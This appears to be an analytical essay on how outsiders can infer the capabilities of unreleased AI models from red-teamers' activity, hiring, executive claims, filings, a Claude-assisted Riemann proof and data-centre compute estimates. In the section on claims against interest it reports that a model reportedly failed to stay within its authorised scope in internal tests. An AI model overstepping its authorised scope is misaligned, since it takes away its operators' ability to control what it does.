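Developers give some outside experts early access to a model so they can look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Reworr, a researcher at Palisade Research, wondered whether these experts post less on Twitter while they are testing. If so, a drop in their activity might reveal a coming release, even if none of them mentioned it.

Reworr took the names of about 30 red-teamers from OpenAI's system cards, collected their posts and compared their activity with the dates of known releases. The red-teamers posted slightly less before launches, but the effect was too weak to be reliable. Reworr blamed the small number of accounts and Twitter's limits on data collection, and suggested following more employees or other companies.

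More accounts would help only up to a point, because a holiday or a big conference could make all of them go quiet before the same launch. To separate the effect of testing from such coincidences, a researcher would need to study many launches and check how often the same people go quiet when no launch follows. Even if this method worked, it would show only that a test was under way.

### Job advertisements and training data

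Hiring is harder to fake than a hint because it costs money, but it mostly shows what a company wants to be able to do. In April 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for a scientist to study what might happen after AGI. The company evidently took the possibility seriously enough to pay for the research, but the job would have made sense whether it expected AGI in two years or in fifteen.

A company may also advertise a job just to replace somebody who left. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to oversee its work on severe risks. Others had held that responsibility before, so the advertisement alone was not a sign of a more dangerous model. Altman's post about the job was more informative, because he wrote that the company's models were beginning to find critical security vulnerabilities.

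Purchases of training data can give more specific clues. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models for training its AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, it said the model averaged 68.4% on OpenAI's own test of spreadsheet tasks like those junior bankers do, up from 59.1%. The purchase had correctly indicated an area of improvement, although OpenAI did not say how much the bankers' work contributed.

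Nobody could have predicted the size of that gain from the hourly rate. A company tends to buy expert examples where its models are still weak, so a large order may indicate weakness as much as progress. The same is true of practice environments, which are simulated workplaces or copies of software where a model attempts a task and a program checks the result. Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the year from September 2025. Spending on that scale made it likely that future Claude models would get more training on long computer tasks, but not that the training would succeed.

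### Departures with public warnings

Employees who resign and issue a warning often give up more than those who post a teaser. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity. His willingness to lose it is strong evidence that he meant it when he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

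An insider's sincere statement doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of a particular model. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned the next month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Both complaints were about the company's priorities, and he could have made them whether its next model was a breakthrough or a disappointment.

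But outsiders tend to look for a secret discovery behind such departures. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in the same week as Leike, people connected his exit with Q*, as Everyday AI recounts. He had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, which would be reason enough to leave. A warning is much better evidence of capability if the person describes what a model did in enough detail for a journalist or an outside tester to check.

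## How much weight do executives' claims about internal models carry?

Executives usually know more about their companies' unreleased models than leakers do, and they speak under their own names. But they also have more reason to exaggerate, because praising the next model may attract customers, investors and researchers. Nobody outside the company can run the model to check their claims.

### Cheap talk and costly claims

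Cheap talk is a claim that carries no added penalty for the speaker if it is false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such talk can still be informative if speaker and listener want similar things, but that it becomes less informative as their interests diverge. An executive has good reason to be accurate when telling a cloud provider how much computing power a launch will need, but less reason when telling investors how capable the model is.

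A false claim pays off for the speaker when

benefit if people believe it > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a boast would bring a company $10 million in extra business and that being exposed as a liar would cost it $50 million. If outsiders have a 5% chance of detecting a lie, the expected cost of lying is $2.5 million, so the boast pays even if it is false. If a public test raises that chance to 90%, the expected cost is $45 million, and the company should make the claim only if it is true.

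Five things make a claim weightier:

- A number. Almost any new model is "better" in some way, but a stated score or rank can be wrong.
- A date. Everyone can see whether a model came out when the executive said it would.
- A test that others can repeat. Critics then don't need access to the company.
- Legal liability. Exposure costs more if investors or regulators can sue.
- Harm to the speaker's own interest. If a claim loses the company money, it has little reason to make it up.

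The formula covers lies but not honest mistakes, because no penalty for lying will deter an executive from repeating a mistaken staff report they believe.

### Six claims and what followed

| Date | Claim | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sam Altman: an internal model ranks about 50th among competitive programmers, and OpenAI may reach first place by the end of the year | In September, OpenAI's models solved more problems than any human team at a major contest | Rank unverified, forecast partly right |
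| April 2025 | Altman: GPT-5 will arrive in a few months and be much better than OpenAI first expected | OpenAI released it on 7 August, exactly on the ECI trend line | Date right, quality untestable |
| October 2025 | Altman: OpenAI aims to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had one | On time, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| March 2026 | Altman, to staff: "Spud" is very strong and will be ready in a few weeks | OpenAI released it 30 days later as GPT-5.5, close to the trend line | Date right, quality true but vague |
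| March 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos is "a step change" | It was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's | True of Anthropic's models, doubtful for the field |
| September 2026 | OpenAI reportedly shelves GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests | OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Credible, but says little about capability |

Both release forecasts were about right. When an executive gives a launch date a few weeks or months ahead, outsiders can soon check it, and customers plan around it. The statements about quality were mostly true as well, but they could hardly have been false. For example, Altman compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier expectations, which outsiders had never seen. These claims are also well known, so they aren't a random sample.

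Altman's claim about programming was the most specific. He presented the rank as the latest in a series of improvements, after OpenAI's o3 model had reached 175th place, but he did not name the model that earned it or publish its results. Whether OpenAI reached first place in 2025 depends on the contest. In July, an OpenAI model came second to a human, Przemysław Dębiak, in a ten-hour final held by the Japanese contest site AtCoder. In September, GPT-5 and an experimental model together solved all 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals, a university contest in which the best human team solved 11.

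### Claims against interest

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A delay costs a company sales and gives its competitors time to catch up, so OpenAI had little reason to invent the problem.

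A sceptic could answer that "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because of possible misuse, got a lot of press attention, and released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 was a research model, and OpenAI gave up little by holding it back. The reported fault in GPT-6.1 is also unflattering, because businesses that let an AI agent into their systems need it to stay within its limits.

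The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had found a real problem. It is much weaker evidence of an unusually capable model, because a model no better than GPT-6 Astra could also overstep its limits if its training went wrong.

### Two claims about mathematics

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and had partial results on another eleven. The problems are named after Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. The episode shows how quickly a specific claim can fail, although it involved a model the public could already use.

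Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reported. On his site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and the OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake. Weil may well have believed what he wrote, so the error probably came from careless checking, which the consequences of lying do not prevent.

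On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeta function's zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge's method also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

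He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this check doesn't require anyone to trust Claude. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

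A Lean proof can still mislead if it proves the wrong statement or contains a hidden assumption. In this case, mathematicians had written the statement before Alpöge had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported adding it to Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Reviewers could therefore compare his theorem with a version he could not have tailored to his proof.

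The day after the announcement, the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean jointly declared "full confidence" in the proof. According to the Russian news article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two comparison tools confirmed that its five main theorems matched the intended statements. A few extra checks, including a full recheck with Lean's standard kernel, were still running on 22 November. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had also verified the code on his own computer.

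Weil and Alpöge both worked for companies that stood to gain from their claims. Readers of Weil's post had to take his word that the problems were unsolved. But anyone reading Alpöge's note could download the proof, so his employer's interests hardly matter in judging whether it is correct.

### What the Riemann proof shows about Claude

The proof shows that, at a minimum, an expert at Anthropic using some version of Claude could solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. The proof also avoids a common weakness of benchmarks, because no developer could have trained a model on an answer that nobody had.

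The announcement also surprised people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecasting site Metaculus still pointed to about 2035 just beforehand. Outsiders had evidently underestimated what AI could do in mathematics, or overestimated how hard the problem was. The second possibility has some support, because on the same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Masullo had an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. Masullo's former thesis adviser considered it credible, although Masullo said it wasn't fit for submission. If his approach works, he was close to a proof on his own.

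Alpöge did not say in his note which Claude model he had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Later accounts, including International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), describe the model as internal or unreleased. That is probably right, but nothing in the Lean code identifies the model, so the proof alone isn't enough to tell how far ahead it was of the Claude models on sale.

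An earlier failure gives a rough idea of the pace of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis, but published a smaller result the model had produced when asked to do so. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, called the result significant progress on a related problem. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had the full proof. A better model could explain the change, but so could more computing power, better guidance or new ideas from elsewhere.

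At least one idea in Anthropic's proof came from outside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the timeline in Alpöge's note begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. OpenAI's 6 October results also included work on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The two companies may therefore have been close in mathematical ability, and OpenAI deserves part of the credit for Anthropic's proof.

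Alpöge has not published his prompts or how much computing power he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The cost could have been very large. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing The Guardian, says OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems on Navier–Stokes, another famous problem. If Anthropic spent a similar amount, some of the success may have come from running Claude on a scale few customers could afford. Outsiders also don't know how many other problems Claude failed to solve.

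Alpöge's share of the work is just as uncertain. He is one of the strongest number theorists of his generation and had wanted to solve this problem since his student days. By his own account, he chose the approach and found a simpler setting in which its main ideas worked, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, comparing the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

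Better records could settle some of these questions. In a 2025 paper, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph as written by a human or an AI and linked to the prompts and transcripts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. With similar records for the Riemann proof, outsiders could give the same prompts to public models and see where those models fail.

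The result's implications outside mathematics are the hardest to judge. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Lean can reject a wrong step at once, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep only those that work, but few other jobs have such an easy and reliable check.

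Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same fact. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the methods should carry over to anything people can test definitively, including ways of making AI better at building AI. The disagreement is mainly about how much of AI research people can test quickly and with little computing power. Researchers can quickly measure whether a piece of code runs faster, but they may need weeks and a lot of computing power to find out whether a new training method helps a large model.

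### Developers' figures for automated research

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own figures on how much AI research their models already do. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI defined its automated research intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also set the goal and judged the result itself. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The system may deserve its name, since human interns need help too, but readers could easily take "automated" to mean that it works without people.

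In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, and Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they have neither the list of tasks nor access to the work.

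Even if the figure is exactly right, it doesn't mean that Anthropic's research is much faster. Suppose Claude finished its 26% instantly and people needed as long as before for the rest. The whole would take 74% of the original time, so the pace would rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

On these assumptions, Claude would have to do half of the work before the pace doubled. Anthropic reported in its system card that it had found no sustained doubling, which is consistent with the 26% figure.

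The calculation leaves out Claude's help with the work that people still lead. If Claude made people 1.5 times as fast at the other 74%, that part would take 0.74 / 1.5, or about 49% of the original time, and the overall pace would about double. If the system card and the 26% describe the same period, Claude's help must have been smaller than that, or something else was holding research back, such as the time needed for supervision or the wait for computing power to run experiments.

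The system card's finding deserves somewhat more weight than the 26% figure, because Anthropic could have impressed investors more by reporting a doubling. But Anthropic also has a reason to avoid finding one, since very fast automated research could require stricter safeguards under its own safety policy. Together, the two figures suggest that Claude's role in research grew quickly in 2026 but had a more modest effect on Anthropic's overall progress.

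### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). False statements about its models could now cost it much more.

US law prohibits private companies, as well as listed ones, from misleading people who buy their shares. The main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, if the speaker knew they were false or was reckless about it. A listed company has far more shareholders, and they can sue together more easily because courts generally presume that investors rely on the market price. A separate rule covers the registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under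 that rule, buyers don't have to prove that a false statement was deliberate.

The legal risk of making a false claim depends on how specific the claim is. If Anthropic made up the 26% figure and put it in a filing, investors who sued could check it against internal records obtained through the court. Claiming "a step change" is much safer, because courts usually treat vague praise as something no reasonable investor would rely on. Listed companies also get some legal protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. Legal risk is therefore a reason to give more weight to exact figures in Anthropic's filings, including its commitments to buy computing power, but hardly any more to an executive's enthusiasm in an interview.

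Regulators have so far found simple falsehoods easier to punish than exaggeration. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. Regulators would find it much harder to prove in court that an unreleased model was not "far ahead" of its competitors.

A listing can also stop a company from announcing good news, because US rules restrict what it may say around a share offering. Alpöge wrote that he had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the proof, and that "there was a constraint to respect", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He did not say what the constraint was, but the offering is the obvious candidate. He found the proof on the Sunday before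 the listing and published it the day after the listing, so people who bought shares on the first day had no public sign of what Claude had helped to do.

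## What do chips, data centres and power deals reveal about training runs?

Anthropic's listing documents also disclose how much computing power the company has agreed to buy. Such figures interest outsiders because training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. Developers and their suppliers have to sign contracts, apply for permits and build in plain view to get these, whatever their executives say about the next model.

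Outsiders first estimate how many chips a site holds, then how large a training run those chips would allow, and finally how capable the resulting model might be. The estimates become less reliable at each step.

### From a building site to a number of chips

Developers buy computing capacity before they train models on it. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Power deals can also become public early. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had agreed in September to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes. But plans can be delayed, as when Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater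 data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

Outsiders can measure a data centre once construction starts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images of freshly cleared land. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of large cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

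The cooling units are the most useful of these, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans in high-resolution images and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The formula includes an overhead because the coolers must also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the whole site's power, Epoch multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others.

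At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Permits may also reveal the planned size of a site before the buildings go up, while satellite images show how much the company has actually built. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so companies normally need an air-quality permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful each one is. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, whose figures for each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

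Epoch AI calculates that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates a site at 1,000 MW, there is about a one-in-five chance that the true figure is below about 710 MW or above 1,400 MW. Large errors usually come from misidentifying equipment. Its researchers once estimated 1,500 MW for the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

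Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If the company hasn't named its chips, Epoch infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It expresses the result in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

A wrong guess about a site's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than a wrong guess about its power. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its power estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 199 to 197 MW, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents because it now thought the site held a different mix of chips.

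### The largest sites

The table gives Epoch AI's five largest sites by IT power at the end of November 2026.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
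| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. The gap between the two is smaller than the typical error, so either could be larger. The order also depends on the measure. Abilene uses less power than New Carlisle but has more computing capacity, because its chips do more work per watt.

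A record-sized data centre is weak evidence that its owner is about to make a leap in AI capabilities. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, so outsiders should expect regular records. Epoch AI already projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

The ranking is also incomplete, because the 99 sites in the database hold only an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 MW harder to spot, and together they could be significant. Local governments differ in which permits they publish, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells a similar satellite-based model to businesses, but that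 the public can't check it.

### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run is simple arithmetic:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is what a chip could do if it never had to wait, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The result is

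100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The formula works well for anyone who knows the inputs. Meta published them in 2024 for its open model Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 31 million H100-hours at roughly 40% utilisation. These figures give an estimate of 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% higher than Meta's own total of 3.8 × 10^25.

Outsiders have to guess most of the inputs when they estimate the compute used in a secret run. If the number of chips could be 20% lower or higher, utilisation could be 30% to 50%, and the run could last 60 to 150 days, the compute estimate ranges from about 1.2 to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a difference of more than six times. The length of the run contributes the most to this range, a factor of 2.5, compared with about 1.7 for utilisation and 1.5 for chips. Satellite images help least with estimating length, because a building looks the same on the first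 day of a run as on the last.

Those two extremes require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction, which will rarely happen if the errors are independent. In that case, a range of about 1.8 to 5.5 × 10^26 is as likely to contain the true value as each of the three input ranges. But a 20% margin of error is optimistic for a chip count estimated from cooling equipment.

The number format can shift the whole range, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. Utilisation also depends on the type of training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training but at most 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time writing out attempts at a task. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning could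 therefore perform far fewer operations on the same chips in the same 90 days.

Epoch AI made such an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, it inferred that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a wide range even though the model was already public.

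Knowing about a training run also gives outsiders little help in predicting when a developer will release the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about five months after training probably ended, but released "Spud" about a month after finishing pre-training.

### Other uses for the same chips

A developer with enough chips for a training run may not be doing one. It uses the same chips to answer customers' requests, test ideas, generate training data and train new models, and can move them between these jobs without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

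Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 went on final training runs. It started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI had spread the research costs over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024, which brought research and development to $5 billion in total. It then estimated that the final training runs of the models released over roughly the following year, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, had cost about $500 million.

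Most of the other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Someone who assumed that OpenAI had spent its whole computing budget on one model would have overestimated the cost of training it by a factor of at least 13.

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are forecasts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of spending on research and development compute at Z.ai (Zhipu) and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs may account for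 a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending.

Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and any developer could break the pattern. One that normally uses 10% of its research chips for final training runs could use half instead, and do a run five times as large with the same buildings and electricity bill.

Outsiders may not know which company is using a site. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus data centre but Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's entry for another site, *Google Omaha*, lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative". The largest tech companies also use their chips for other work, such as cloud services and recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory each get about half of their parent company's capacity.

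### Can power fluctuations reveal a training run?

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then wait together while they exchange results. They also all stop when the software saves progress or something fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that such pauses could instantly change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. Customers' requests arrive independently, so serving them produces a smoother load that rises and falls with the time of day.

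In principle, someone with second-by-second power measurements could use this difference to recognise a large run and see when it started and ended, which would remove the biggest uncertainty in the formula. Utilities and grid operators are in a much better position to do this than the public, because satellite images of cooling units show a site's capacity rather than its actual consumption. Average consumption wouldn't help much either. Epoch AI puts it at 60–80% of capacity for AI data centres in general, and a site could reach that level by training models, serving customers or both.

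The method is also becoming less dependable. Sudden swings in power use can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them out, for example by using batteries or running useless calculations on idle chips. The pattern can therefore disappear even if nobody is trying to hide a training run. Reinforcement learning makes training still harder to recognise, because a model generating thousands of practice answers uses power much as it would when answering customers.

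### What Anthropic's filings disclose

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 without a total for its computing commitments, so journalists added up the contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542–567 billion, while Tom's Hardware got about $782–807 billion from the same document. A week later Anthropic disclosed the total, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported as $895.4 billion. A further amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion.

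Anthropic has signed these commitments, but much of the spending extends through 2045 and is unrelated to any model it is training now. According to Observer, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. At $2 an hour per H100, which Epoch AI considers typical, that would rent about four million H100s for the year. Anthropic evidently expects to have enough chips for much larger runs than GPT-4.5's, but it also needs them to serve its customers.

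Some of the contracts are also easy to end. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI into 2029, but Tom's Hardware notes that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. The commitments to Google and Amazon are much firmer, because Anthropic owes them a minimum whether or not it uses the chips.

The accounts roughly show how Anthropic divides its computing power. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66%, or $5.9 billion, to training, research and internal use. The $5.9 billion includes staff use of Claude as well as experiments and final training runs. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it chooses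 between them.

The third quarter shows how hard it is to infer a training run from such figures. Anthropic's computing costs rose from $5.6 billion to about $9.8 billion in three months, and about half of the new total was for capacity rented at short notice. Either a rush to train a large model or growing customer demand could explain this. Revenue grew by 47% in the same quarter, and Anthropic says it buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has. Such capacity also costs considerably more per chip, so the number of chips must have grown more slowly than spending.

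Two passages in the filings revealed more about unreleased models than the sums of money did. In one, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Outsiders therefore knew, a month before the Axios report, that Anthropic planned such a model and that it would come later than the company had intended.

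In the first amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Rijo found this in the risk factors, the section of a prospectus that lists what might go wrong. Lawyers prefer to list too many risks rather than too few, so the statement doesn't mean Anthropic was certain of the acceleration. But companies usually describe risks in general terms, and this claim was specific and Anthropic had not made it a week earlier.

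### GPT-5 and the larger run that did not happen

Until 2025, outsiders had a simple way to predict the size of OpenAI's next big model. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Data centres were growing, and OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Outsiders therefore had reason to expect a much larger training run for GPT-5.

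Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The exact figures are uncertain, and the comparison covers only the final training runs. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

The explanation is reinforcement learning. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, which covers everything after it. Around September 2024, they learned to get much more out of post-training, and Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let them cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get the same result with only $20 million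 of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

Outsiders were right about OpenAI's chips but mispredicted how it would use them. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, practice tasks and time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result in August.

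Compute was also a poor guide to quality for models other than GPT-5. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet Epoch AI found that most leading models in that period, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its best competitors.

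Epoch expected the shift to be temporary because developers were increasing reinforcement learning so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total. After that, each further increase would be expensive.

### From a run to a capability

Even an exact compute figure for a training run would leave its result uncertain, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly three times a year, although their range of 5 to 14 months allows anything from 1.8 to 5.3 times. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the gain was about four times a year. The tenfold saving that Epoch attributes to a single development, reasoning methods,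 is larger than any of these yearly gains.

Better training methods have the same effect as extra chips, but outsiders can't photograph them. Suppose two developers each complete a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but one uses methods a year ahead of the other's. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the run with the newer methods is equivalent to one of 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods. If they become ten times as efficient, it is equivalent to one of 3 × 10^27. This uncertainty about methods is at least as large as the uncertainty about the size of the run.

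A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's compute total should then include the compute that went into the larger one. If the larger model is unreleased, outsiders may see only an unexpectedly good small model.

Compute is more useful for ruling things out. With 5,000 H100s and 150 days, a start-up could reach about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, less than a tenth of the total in the earlier example. If the start-up claimed to have trained a frontier model from scratch, outsiders should suspect that it had rented chips elsewhere, built on another company's model or found a very large gain in efficiency.

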